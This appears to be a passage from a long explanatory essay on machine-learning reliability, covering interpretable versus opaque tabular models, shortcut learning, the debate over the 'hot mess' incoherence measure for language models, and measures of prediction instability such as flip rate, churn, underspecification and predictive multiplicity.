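*XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat older interpretable models on nearly all its datasets, which suggests that the older ones were less accurate than an interpretable model can be. It still performed slightly worse than XGBoost, a program that builds many decision trees in sequence, on three datasets. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the latest tabular foundation models have a win rate of about 83 percent on a benchmark of 189 classification tasks run by the company NeuralkAI. A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, so a model could win every comparison by a tenth of a percentage point and score 100 percent.

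*Beyond IID* also puts these models ahead on small, ordinary tables, but it is a poor test of Rudin's claim because its only readable models are linear and logistic regression. It includes no additive models or carefully optimised scorecards. Its results for large tables also need care, because the benchmark did not run two of the three foundation models on more than 100,000 training rows and gave them the scores of a default random forest instead.

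Some researchers are trying to make foundation models less opaque while keeping their accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last layer of such a model so that every prediction is a weighted average of the training labels. If three earlier users have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two watched the film, the prediction is 0.8. The altered models performed about as well as the originals on 55 datasets. A reader can see how much each earlier user counted, but a large network still computes the weights in a way that remains opaque. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds interpretable structure inside one of these networks, though such work is at an early stage.

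*xRFM* has a built-in summary of which inputs its predictions depend on, and it had the best results on 100 regression datasets (where the output is a quantity) against 31 other methods. Those methods included an older version of TabPFN than the one in *Beyond IID*. xRFM's summary may be useful, but unlike Rudin's scorecards, it doesn't let a person compute a prediction by hand.

Rudin's case is strong for noisy tabular data whose columns mean something to people, such as credit records. A team with such data should at least try a good scorecard or additive model and measure the difference in accuracy before choosing an opaque model. Her case is weaker where outcomes are predictable and small gains matter, and nobody has produced a comparably simple model for tasks such as translation.

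### Errors that good scores hide

A model can have a low average error because it relies on a pattern that predicts the outcome in the available data but has no dependable connection to that outcome. Researchers call this shortcut learning. John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays and noticed that it was picking up on the word "portable" printed on some of the images. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room, so the word is a clue that a patient is seriously ill, but it is not evidence of what is in the patient's lungs.

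Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, half of them from portable machines. Pneumonia is present in 60 percent of the portable images and 10 percent of the others. A model that used only this clue, diagnosing pneumonia whenever it found the word, would be right 750 times. Testing it on more images from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the same clue would work on them. At a clinic that uses portable machines for everyone, and where 20 percent of patients have pneumonia, the model would diagnose every patient with pneumonia and be right 20 percent of the time.

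Simple models can take shortcuts too. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk had learned a pattern that came from how hospitals treated them. Complexity makes it less likely that somebody notices the shortcut. If "portable machine: 3 points" is a line on a scorecard, a doctor can object to it before the hospital uses the scorecard. In an image network, the same rule is spread over many weights, and no single weight stands for "portable."

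Rudin's keynote describes a case from New York, where models recommended which of the power grid's manholes to repair. The black-box models looked accurate but failed in practice, and engineers could not understand their recommendations or troubleshoot them. With interpretable models, the engineers could find mistakes, and accuracy improved. This is a single case reported by an advocate of interpretable models, but it shows how a model can lose accuracy because nobody can correct it.

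An unexpected pattern can be useful. Rudin's team also studied a black box that predicts breast cancer years ahead from mammograms, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, a useful sign of risk that researchers had not recognised before. The team then built a much simpler model around this sign that did nearly as well. People need to see what a model relies on before they can reject bad clues or learn from good ones.

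Interactions also make faults harder to find, because a fault may affect only rare combinations of inputs. In a model that only adds, a wrong number for film A would affect everyone who had watched A, while a wrong AB term in a model with interactions would affect only people who had watched both films. If one user in a hundred has watched each film, independently of the other, a test set of 10,000 users would contain about one person who had watched both.

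One component can also compensate for a fault in another. Suppose a bug in the viewing log of the simpler recommender, 0.4A + 0.3B, records every viewing of A as 2 instead of 1. Training compensates by setting A's number to 0.2, and every score comes out right, so no test of the outputs can find the bug. Later an engineer repairs the log. A user who has watched both films now scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 instead of 0.7 and loses the recommendation, so a correct repair has produced a new error. Someone might notice the halved number in a formula this short, but a deep network may have millions of numbers, and training adjusts each layer to work with whatever the earlier layers produce.

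### Errors that change from run to run

Average error doesn't show whether complex models err less predictably, because that depends on variance alone. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error and bias can fall while variance rises, so researchers have to measure variance separately. But variance does not rise steadily with model size. Belkin and colleagues note that training networks well below the interpolation threshold can be highly sensitive to the starting values, so their test results vary a lot. Nakkiran and colleagues found that combining several networks helped significantly near the threshold, as one would expect if variance is high there.

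Language models have a further source of variance, since one trained model can answer the same question differently each time. Hägele and colleagues studied how much of a model's error comes from this variance. They were testing an idea from their co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023) that more intelligent agents pursue goals less consistently, making them more of a "hot mess". They used models that were current in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety.

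They ran each model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into bias and variance. This variance is across runs of one fixed model, whereas the derivation above averages over repeated trainings. The results therefore don't directly measure how much two separately trained copies of a model would differ.

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if all its error comes from variance. Because it is a ratio, it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 0.03 and a variance of 0.01, and a strong model has 0.001 and 0.003. Error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.75, although the strong model has less than a third of the variance and a tenth of the error.

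Hägele and colleagues' clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher, in every setting, for groups of questions that had prompted longer reasoning. On the coding problems, it also rose with the number of actions a model took. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher on the hardest ones, though the researchers call therise on the hardest questions noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose.

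Models might reason longer because a question is harder. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the question itself could still explain this result. Perhaps a short argument can make only one answer to a given question look plausible, while longer arguments can support several. Short attempts would then agree and long ones would differ because of the question, whichever model was answering.

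Changing the amount of reasoning directly gives better evidence about the cause. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning is often a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes instead that models lose track of information they received early in a long task. It predicts that repeating the information just before the decision would correct many of these errors, but reports no test.

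The claims about size drew more criticism. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM argues that the results on size are mixed at best and that "incoherence" is a misleading name. A model with very small variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent even though it hardly ever made a mistake. RobertM points out that in the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest.

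Sohl-Dickstein replied that parts of the accompanying blog post had been sloppy, but defended the paper. He described the link between a model's intelligence and the incoherence of its errors as complex, and the link between task length and incoherence as "extremely robust". The second claim answers doubts about whether the correlation with length exists, but not the critique about task difficulty, which never disputed that correlation. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues now describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and incoherence.

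Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, later found a more serious problem by running invented answers through the paper's own code. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets an error-incoherence of 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct one once gets 0.125. Over a set of multiple-choice questions, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers.

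This can make a better model look worse. Suppose two models each answer two questions ten times. The small model is right six times on one question and gives the same wrong answer all ten times on the other. Four of its answers are unusual and 14 are wrong, so the ratio is 0.29. The large model is right nine times on one question and eight times on the other. Three of its answers are unusual and only those three are wrong, so the ratio is 1. The large model's answers vary less and are wrong much less often, but its error-incoherence is more than three times as high.

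Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three families. This is evidence against the claim that larger language models are less consistent on hard questions. It weakens the result about reasoning length less, because the flaw raises the original measure as accuracy rises, and the models are less accurate on questions that prompt longer reasoning.

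Their own experiments show that inconsistency can change a great deal while model size stays the same. They asked models each of 175 clear questions 20 times and used another language model to sort the answers into incompatible positions. Answers from leading commercial models fell into an average of about 1.06 positions per question, while those from a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on insecure code fell into about 2.4. Other versions, trained further on politically slanted answers about economics, were also less consistent than the original, but mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored the original's level of consistency.

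## What performance instability means and how it is measured

Performance instability is a change in a model's accuracy or individual outputs caused by something that should not matter, such as the random seed used in training. For example, if a streaming service retrains its recommender overnight on the same records but with a new seed, a user may no longer get a film recommendation they would have got yesterday, even though neither the user nor the film has changed.

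Calling a model unstable means little without saying what was altered and which results changed. A model can be stable under one kind of change and very unstable under another, and its average score can stay the same while many of its predictions change.

### Kinds of change

Training a network twice in the same way can produce two different models. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, repeatedly trained a network to sort small pictures into ten categories, using the same starting values and the same order of examples each time. The copies were identical when trained on ordinary processors, but on graphics chips, the usual hardware for training networks, two copies disagreed on an average of 3.7 percent of the test pictures. Graphics chips add numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, which causes tiny rounding differences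 that grow during training.

Changing the seed has a larger effect. In the same experiment, it led to different predictions for about 8 percent of the pictures, even on ordinary processors.

Researchers can also change the training data, either by collecting a second sample from the same population or by bootstrapping the sample they have. To bootstrap a set of 1,000 records, they draw 1,000 times at random, putting each record back before the next draw, so some records appear more than once and others not at all.

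After a model is trained, its input may vary in ways that ought to be harmless, such as noise in a scan or different wordings of the same question to a language model. The patients may also stop resembling those in the training data as time passes or when a hospital in another town starts using the model.

People must judge whether a change should affect a model's predictions, because no formula can determine this. A random seed contains no information about anyone, so changing it should never alter a prediction. A second random sample does contain information, but it is no better than the first, so a patient has no reason to accept a prediction based on one rather than the other. Using next year's data, however, may rightly change predictions a great deal.

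### What can move

*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) distinguishes four levels at which a model's risk estimates can be stable: the mean, the distribution, the estimates for subgroups, and the estimates for individuals. In one simulation, Riley and Collins drew 1,000 samples of 100 people each from a population in which half had the outcome, and fitted a model to each sample. The mean estimated risk was between about 0.42 and 0.58 for 95 percent of the models, but the estimates for one person whose true risk was about 0.5 ranged from 0.14 to 0.85.

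A ranked list can change even more than individual predictions, because a small change in scores can reorder the items at the top. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied models that predict molecular properties, which chemists use to decide what to make and test next. They measured the overlap between the top-ten lists from two retrainings, as Betello and colleagues did for films. The overlap averaged between 0.03 and 0.56, depending on the dataset. At 0.03, two lists usually share at most one molecule.

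The average score is often the steadiest of these. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a larger network on ImageNet, its accuracy stayed at about 76 percent from run to run, while two runs disagreed on 15.2 percent of the images. But the average can also vary between runs. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (Yuan and Zobel, 2025) reports F1-scores for nine kinds of model trained on text tasks such as detecting fake news, using 100 seeds for each. The F1-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a model's positive answers are right with how many of the actual positives it finds. Logistic regression and two other traditional methods gave the same score every time. The language networks had a standard deviation of at least 0.07 in nine of eleven cases, although researchers have treated differences below 0.02 as evidence that one method beats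 another. One network, T5, was much steadier, at 0.02. Yuan and Zobel did not tune the networks to each task, and more careful training might have narrowed the spread.

### Error, uncertainty and new evidence

Measures of instability cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time it is retrained. As Prastalo and Jablonka put it, "a stably wrong model looks identical to a stably right one". For example, a recommender that gives every user a score of 0.1 never recommends the film, however often the service retrains it. It is perfectly stable, but it is wrong about the users who have watched both A and B, 80 percent of whom would watch the film.

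Instability and error overlap, since two models that are always right must always agree. On ImageNet, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found disagreement on about 6 percent of the images that a network classified correctly and about 45 percent of those it got wrong.

Instability also differs from the uncertainty in a model's own output. A model that gives a patient a risk of 0.95 after one training run and 0.05 after the next is unstable, even though each prediction is confident. If it gave 0.5 after every run, its predictions would be highly uncertain but stable.

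A model designed to express its uncertainty well can still be unstable. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues trained networks on half of a set of mortgage records and then on all of it. An ordinary network changed its answer for 4.2 percent of the test cases, and one designed to estimate its uncertainty changed its answer for 12 percent. The second network's uncertainty estimates still helped to show which of its answers were likely to change. In Prastalo and Jablonka's study of ordinary networks, uncertainty was also a useful but incomplete guide to which predictions would change. The least confident tenth of a single model's predictions contained 21 to 47 percent of all the changes, and the tenth that had varied most between retrainings contained 25 to 60 percent.

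A service may also introduce chance deliberately, for example by drawing each evening's recommendation from twenty suitable films. Its designers can then state how much variation to expect. If the recommendation changes because the model was retrained overnight with a different random seed, the variation is unintended and probably hasn't been measured.

New evidence is a harder case because a good model should respond to it. If a user who has watched only A now watches B, the score should rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The population can also change, which engineers call data drift. Suppose the new film wins a prize, and the share of users in the "A only" row who would watch it rises from 30 to 60 percent. If the service never retrains the model, the score for these users stays at 0.3, which is now too low. A retrained model would correctly start recommending the film to them.

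To tell such a change from instability, the service could train ten copies of the model on bootstrap samples of the old records and ten on bootstrap samples of the new ones. If all the old copies predict no and all the new ones predict yes, the new records changed the prediction. If both groups split seven to three in the same direction, a change from one version to the next may have been due to chance.

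### Interval width and flip rate

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose two measures of how much one person's prediction moves. Both start by retraining the model B times and collecting the B scores for that person. The empirical prediction interval width is

width = Q(1 − α/2) − Q(α/2)

where Q(q) is the value below which a fraction q of the scores fall. Miller and Blume set α to 0.05, which gives the width of the middle 95 percent. With 100 models, this means roughly ignoring the two or three highest and lowest scores and measuring the distance between the extremes of the rest.

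The empirical decision flip rate applies when a cutoff turns scores into decisions. It is the share of all pairs of models that disagree. If k of the B models say yes,

flip rate = k(B − k) / [B(B − 1)/2]

Suppose ten retrained recommenders give a user scores of 0.42, 0.46, 0.49, 0.52, 0.55, 0.57, 0.60, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.70. The cutoff is 0.5, so seven models predict yes and three predict no. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the predictions differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of them, so the flip rate is 21/45, or about 0.47.

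A flip rate of 0.47 is close to the highest possible value. Ten models disagree most when they split five to five, so that 25 of the 45 pairs disagree, a rate of 0.56. With many models, the maximum approaches one half. A rate of 0.47 therefore means that the decision is nearly a coin toss, not about halfway between stable and unstable.

The flip rate treats all ten models alike, but a user gets predictions only from the one the service deployed. The classification instability index used in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the share of retrained models that disagree with the original. Here, the index is 0.3 if the original model recommended the film and 0.7 if it did not, meaning that most of the retrained models would have recommended it.

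Width does not determine the flip rate. The ten scores above span 0.28. Adding 0.2 to each leaves the width unchanged, but every model then predicts yes and the flip rate falls to zero. If instead three models give 0.49 and seven give 0.51, the scores span only 0.02 and the flip rate is still 0.47.

### Churn between versions

Companies more often ask how many predictions will change when they replace one version of a model with the next. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, named this quantity churn:

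churn(f₁, f₂) = share of cases x for which f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)

The predictions form a grid with a row for each person and a column for each model. The flip rate compares the entries in one row, while churn compares two columns. The flip rate averaged over all people equals churn averaged over all pairs of models. Neither measure uses the correct answers, so a company can estimate churn on millions of unlabelled cases.

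The same improvement in accuracy can come with very different amounts of churn. In Cormier and colleagues' example, the old version is 90 percent accurate and the new one 91 percent. At best, the new version corrects 1 percent of the cases and changes nothing else, so churn is 1 percent. At worst, it corrects all of the old version's errors, which are 10 percent of the cases, and makes new errors on another 9 percent, so churn is 19 percent. Higher churn also makes it harder for engineers to confirm that the new version is better. They would need to label ten changed predictions in the best case and almost a thousand in the worst.

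The 19 percent is the sum of the two error rates, and churn cannot exceed that sum. This limit is of little use for models that make many errors. Two ImageNet networks that are each wrong 24 percent of the time could disagree on up to 48 percent of the images, about three times what Bhojanapalli and colleagues observed.

Prastalo and Jablonka measured churn on nine chemistry datasets, comparing all 45 pairs of ten bootstrap retrainings for each. Depending on the dataset, accuracy differed between two retrainings by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, while 8.0 to 21.8 percent of individual predictions changed. On the three datasets with the most uneven classes, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as those for the more common class, so overall churn can understate the instability of a subgroup.

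Smaller updates cause less churn. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared ordinary networks trained on 95 percent of the records with networks trained on all of them. Between the two, 2.8 percent of predictions changed on income data, 2.9 percent on credit data and 0.7 percent on the much larger set of mortgage data. Even a small percentage can mean that a lender refuses some people it would have approved using the old version.

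### A hundred retrainings

Miller and Blume tested whether models with nearly equal accuracy are also equally stable. They first simulated patients with five measurements, three that affected the outcome and two that were noise. Because they had written the formula that produced the outcomes, they knew every patient's true risk. They trained each model 100 times and applied every copy to the same 10,000 test patients.

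Two of the five models were ordinary logistic regressions, which add up the weighted inputs and convert the total to a probability. One used an exact solver, which always finds the same answer for the same data, and the other used the batch-by-batch training common for neural networks. The third model, a polynomial logistic regression, added squares and products of the inputs and also used an exact solver. The last two were neural networks, one small and one large.

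Miller and Blume ran the experiment with 500 training patients and again with 5,000. In one condition they drew new training patients for every copy, and in the other they kept the patients fixed and changed only the seed. The widths below are for test patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, and the accuracies are averages over models trained on new samples of 500 patients.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Width, new data, 500 | Width, new seed, 500 | Width, new data, 5,000 | Width, new seed, 5,000 |
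|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, exact solver | 6 | 73.4% | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic, batch training | 6 | 73.8% | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Polynomial logistic | 21 | 72.4% | 0.407 | 0 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Small network | 281 | 73.6% | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Large network | 33,841 | 73.0% | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

With 500 training patients, the most and least accurate models differ in accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Yet for a patient in this group, the large network's estimates spread over 49 percentage points, and the exact logistic regression's over 26. At a cutoff of about 0.53, their flip rates are 0.398 and 0.304, respectively. A flip rate of 0.398 would result if 73 of the 100 networks made one decision and 27 made the other.

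Models with more parameters were not always less stable. The polynomial model, with 21 parameters, was slightly less stable than the small network, with 281, although the two were almost equal with 5,000 patients. It is also necessary to say whether the seed or the data changed, because the polynomial model's predictions varied a great deal with the data but never with the seed.

Miller and Blume recommend making individual stability a main criterion for choosing between models of similar accuracy. Their results support this, but the simulation probably favours logistic regression. A logistic formula generated the outcomes, so the flexible models had little additional structure to capture. With a more complicated pattern, the simplest model might have been just as stable but less accurate.

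The amount of data also mattered more than the choice of model. With 5,000 patients, even the large network had a width of 0.154, compared with 0.260 for the exact logistic regression with 500. Even simple models can be unstable when data are scarce. Riley and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with eight inputs to records from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments, to predict who would die within 30 days. They refitted it to 500 bootstrap samples. With all 40,830 patients, someone whose original estimate was 0.2 got estimates between 0.15 and 0.25. With only 500 patients, of whom 35 had died, the estimates for such a person ranged from about 0 to 0.8.

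The c-statistic, a standard summary of performance, barely reflected this. It measures how often the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died, across all pairs in which one patient died and one survived. It was between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95 percent of the models from the small sample.

### Seeds compared with data

Miller and Blume also claim that, for the neural networks, changing only the seed causes instability "comparable in magnitude" to that from drawing new training data. Their figures for 500 patients do not support this. The large network's width was 0.137 with new seeds and 0.491 with new data, so changing the seed produced a little over a quarter as much spread. If the scores have a similarly shaped distribution in both cases, variance is proportional to the square of the width, and changing the seed produced only about 8 percent as much variance. The flip rates, 0.062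 and 0.398, differ by a larger factor than the widths.

The claim is more reasonable at 5,000 patients, where the widths are 0.093 and 0.154, a ratio of 60 percent. Extra data greatly reduced the instability caused by the data but reduced the instability caused by the seed much less. The seed may therefore matter relatively more in large datasets, which would fit the 15 percent disagreement on ImageNet, where the training images did not change. However, each of Miller and Blume's seed-only figures comes from one fixed training set, and another set might have given a different ratio.

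The claim best fits the batch-trained logistic regression, although it was not about that model. With 5,000 patients, the model had widths of 0.105 with new seeds and 0.114 with new data. It has six parameters and a single best solution, which the exact solver finds every time. The variation must therefore come from batch training stopping at slightly different points near that solution, so a team could remove it by changing the solver and keeping the model.

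When results vary with the random seed, researchers can cheat by choosing a seed that gives the result they want. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) describes a hypothetical statistician whose trial finds that a drug has no effect. The statistician repeats the same analysis with another seed, gets a significant effect, and reports that instead.

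To rule this out, Williams and Schuler define a method as stable for a given dataset if, for every person of interest, two seeds give predictions at least ε apart with a probability of no more than δ. They prove that anyone can meet this standard by averaging enough models, each trained on a different random part of the data. For scores between 0 and 1, the required number is at most

V = (ln(2k/δ)/ε²) × (1 + 2ε/3)

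where k is the number of people. For one person, with ε and δ both 0.1, this gives 320 models. For 10,000 people it gives about 1,300, though fewer would usually do because the formula assumes the worst possible variance.

This guarantee covers changes of seed but not new training data. Prastalo and Jablonka tested whether averaging reduces disagreement between models trained on different bootstrap samples. Averaging five networks that shared one sample and differed only in their starting values did not consistently reduce it, but averaging five networks trained on five different samples cut it by 40 to 54 percent. A team that wants stable predictions therefore has to know whether it is guarding against changes in the seed or in the training data.

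### Wide intervals and steady decisions

A large spread in someone's estimated risk changes a decision only if the estimates fall on both sides of the cutoff. In Miller and Blume's simulation, estimates from the large network trained on 500 patients had a width of 0.411 for people with a true risk between 0.2 and 0.3, not much less than for people near the cutoff of 0.53. But the flip rate for these lower-risk people was only 0.022, because nearly all of their estimates stayed below the cutoff.

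Miller and Blume found the same separation in the GUSTO-I data. They compared a logistic regression with nine parameters and a neural network with 34,381, retraining each 100 times. About 7 percent of the patients had died, so a rule that predicted survival for everybody would be right 93 percent of the time, which makes accuracy a weak test here. The network's estimates varied much more than the logistic regression's, and they varied most for high-risk patients. The cutoff for action was also about 0.07, far below most of that variation, so a patient whose estimates range from 0.2 to 0.6 counts as high-risk every time.

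Whether the width matters for such a patient depends on how the estimate is used. It may not matter if the doctor is only deciding whether to treat. Riley and colleagues likewise accept that a range from 0.3 to 1 may be harmless when doctors act at a threshold of 0.05 or 0.1. But the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 is important if the doctor also uses the estimate to tell a family what to expect, or to decide which of two high-risk patients gets the last bed in intensive care.

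Refitting a model can also reclassify patients whose original estimates were some distance from the cutoff. With the model that Riley and colleagues fitted to 500 patients and a cutoff of 0.1, some patients with an original estimate of 0.2 had a 15 to 20 percent chance of falling below the cutoff in a refitted model.

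## Why equally accurate models disagree about the same person

Retraining a model can change a person's result without changing the model's accuracy, because the training data and a test score seldom narrow the choice to one model. Many models may fit the data about equally well, and something arbitrary, such as the random seed, then determines which one training produces. Researchers call this underspecification.

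### The recommender and its twin

Suppose that everyone in the streaming service's records who watched film A also watched film C, and vice versa, perhaps because the service used to offer the two as a double bill. The recommender so far has been f = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB. Replacing A with C gives a twin:

g = 0.1 + 0.2C + 0.1B + 0.4BC

A and C are equal in every record, so f and g give every recorded user the same score. The two models therefore have the same training loss and the same accuracy on any records the service held back for testing. A larger test set of the same kind would not distinguish f from g.

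Now the service starts offering the films separately, and a user watches A and B but not C. This user scores 0.8 under f and 0.2 under g, so one model recommends the new film and the other does not.

Training has no way to choose between the two except by where it starts. Suppose the model has a separate number for each of A, C, AB and BC, and that these begin at random values. Because A and C are equal in every record, each training step changes A's number and C's number by the same amount. Training can bring their total to 0.2, but the gap between them stays what it was at the start. The numbers for AB and BC likewise reach a total of 0.4 and keep their original gap. After training, the user who has watched A and B but not C gets

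score = 0.5 + (d + e)/2

where d is the amount by which A's number exceeded C's at the start, and e is the same gap for AB and BC. The result is f if d is 0.2 and e is 0.4, and g if d is −0.2 and e is −0.4. If the starting values favour each film equally often, half of all seeds lead to a recommendation.

### From Rashomon to underspecification

Many different models can fit the same data with about the same error. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. Breiman's simplest example is a linear model limited to five of 30 inputs. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights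 and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

A Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose aggregate performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Models that tie for the best performance belong to the same set even if the tolerance is zero. Breiman was mainly worried about people who use a model to learn which inputs matter, since an equally good model might have led them to a different conclusion. Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that because of the Rashomon effect, analysts cannot determine which model generated the data.

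D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that identically trained copies of such models often fail differently on new kinds of data. Misleading clues in the training data, like the word "portable" on the chest X-rays, are a common explanation for these failures, but they can't be the whole explanation because they should make all the copies fail in the same way.

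Researchers trained copies of a model that differed only in small arbitrary choices, usually the random seed, and checked that they all did equally well on an ordinary test. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way. For image recognition, they used 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, and 30 of a larger one, BiT. The table gives the average accuracy on each test, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

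| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| The same, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| The same, with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet, familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, accuracy varied little between copies, but two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51 percent of the images, compared with 25 percent of ordinary photographs of the same types of object.

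The medical results were more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The difference was larger than the smaller number of images would explain (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions varied noticeably in their accuracy for one of four skin types (p = 0.03). Four such tests would produce at least one result like that by chance about one time in nine, and D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory.

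A seed can also affect how strongly a model relies on a stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies had similar test scores but differed in how closely their tendency to match an occupation with "a woman" rather than "a man" tracked the share of women in that occupation. The correlation was 0.7 in some copies and 0.3 in others.

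Simple models can be underspecified too. Some models that predict a trait from a person's genes use one genetic variant to represent a cluster of variants that tend to occur together, much as A and C did in the service's records. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of this kind to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of variants to represent the clusters. The models did about equally well on British test data. Their accuracy for non-British people varied far more and was only weakly correlated with their accuracy for British people (a rank correlation of 0.135).

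Even a correct formula with two unknowns can be underspecified. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.4 with a D of 5 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.3 with a D of 10. Both pairs fit early case counts equally well, but in the standard model about 15 percent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and 30 percent with the second.

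Later work with other networks confirmed the main pattern. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of a smaller network on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of test images. The estimated standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points for ordinary photographs and 0.26 for sketches of the same kinds of object.

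### Ambiguity and discrepancy

f and g agree about everyone in the records and conflict only over new kinds of user. Equally accurate models can also conflict over people in the records, if each model makes its errors on different people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity.

Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, as in an example where models predict which of 100 users will watch a new film. Of these users, 25 have watched neither film A nor film B, 25 only A, 25 only B, and 25 both. The users who watch the new film are those who have watched exactly one of A and B. A model that only adds the separate effects of A and B cannot get all four groups right, but four such models can each get three right and miss a different one. All four are 75 percent accurate, yet any two of them disagree about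 50 users, and every user gets a wrong prediction from one of them.

Marx and colleagues measure such conflict in two ways. Both start from the most accurate model, h₀, which a team would normally deploy:

ambiguity = share of people for whom at least one model in the Rashomon set disagrees with h₀

discrepancy = largest share of people about whom any single model in the set disagrees with h₀

In the film example, ambiguity is 100 percent and discrepancy is 50 percent. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result depends on the choice of model, and discrepancy is the largest share of results a team could change by switching models once. Discrepancy cannot exceed twice the error rate of h₀ plus the tolerance, for the same reason that churn cannot exceed the sum of two error rates.

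Marx and colleagues applied the measures to eight American datasets on recidivism, mostly rearrest after an earlier offence. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled one of these datasets, covering 5,380 people, to study a risk tool called COMPAS. The best linear model made wrong predictions for a third of these people. Ambiguity was 44 percent and discrepancy 17 percent among linear models at most one percentage point less accurate than the best one. Across all eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent.

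These figures are worst cases. For each person, Marx and colleagues searched for the most accurate linear model that would reverse that person's prediction, and counted the person if that model was within the tolerance. When they instead fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10 percent and a discrepancy of 7 percent. So 44 percent of people would get a different prediction from at least one defensible model, but far fewer would see their result change if a team refitted the model.

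The conflicts may also affect some groups more than others. For predictions of violent rearrest, ambiguity was 73 percent among African Americans and 37 percent among white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studied predicted probabilities of rearrest, found ambiguity of 39 percent among African Americans, 49 percent among white people and 98 percent among Hispanic people. The most affected group differs between the two results, so a team has to measure ambiguity by group for its own model.

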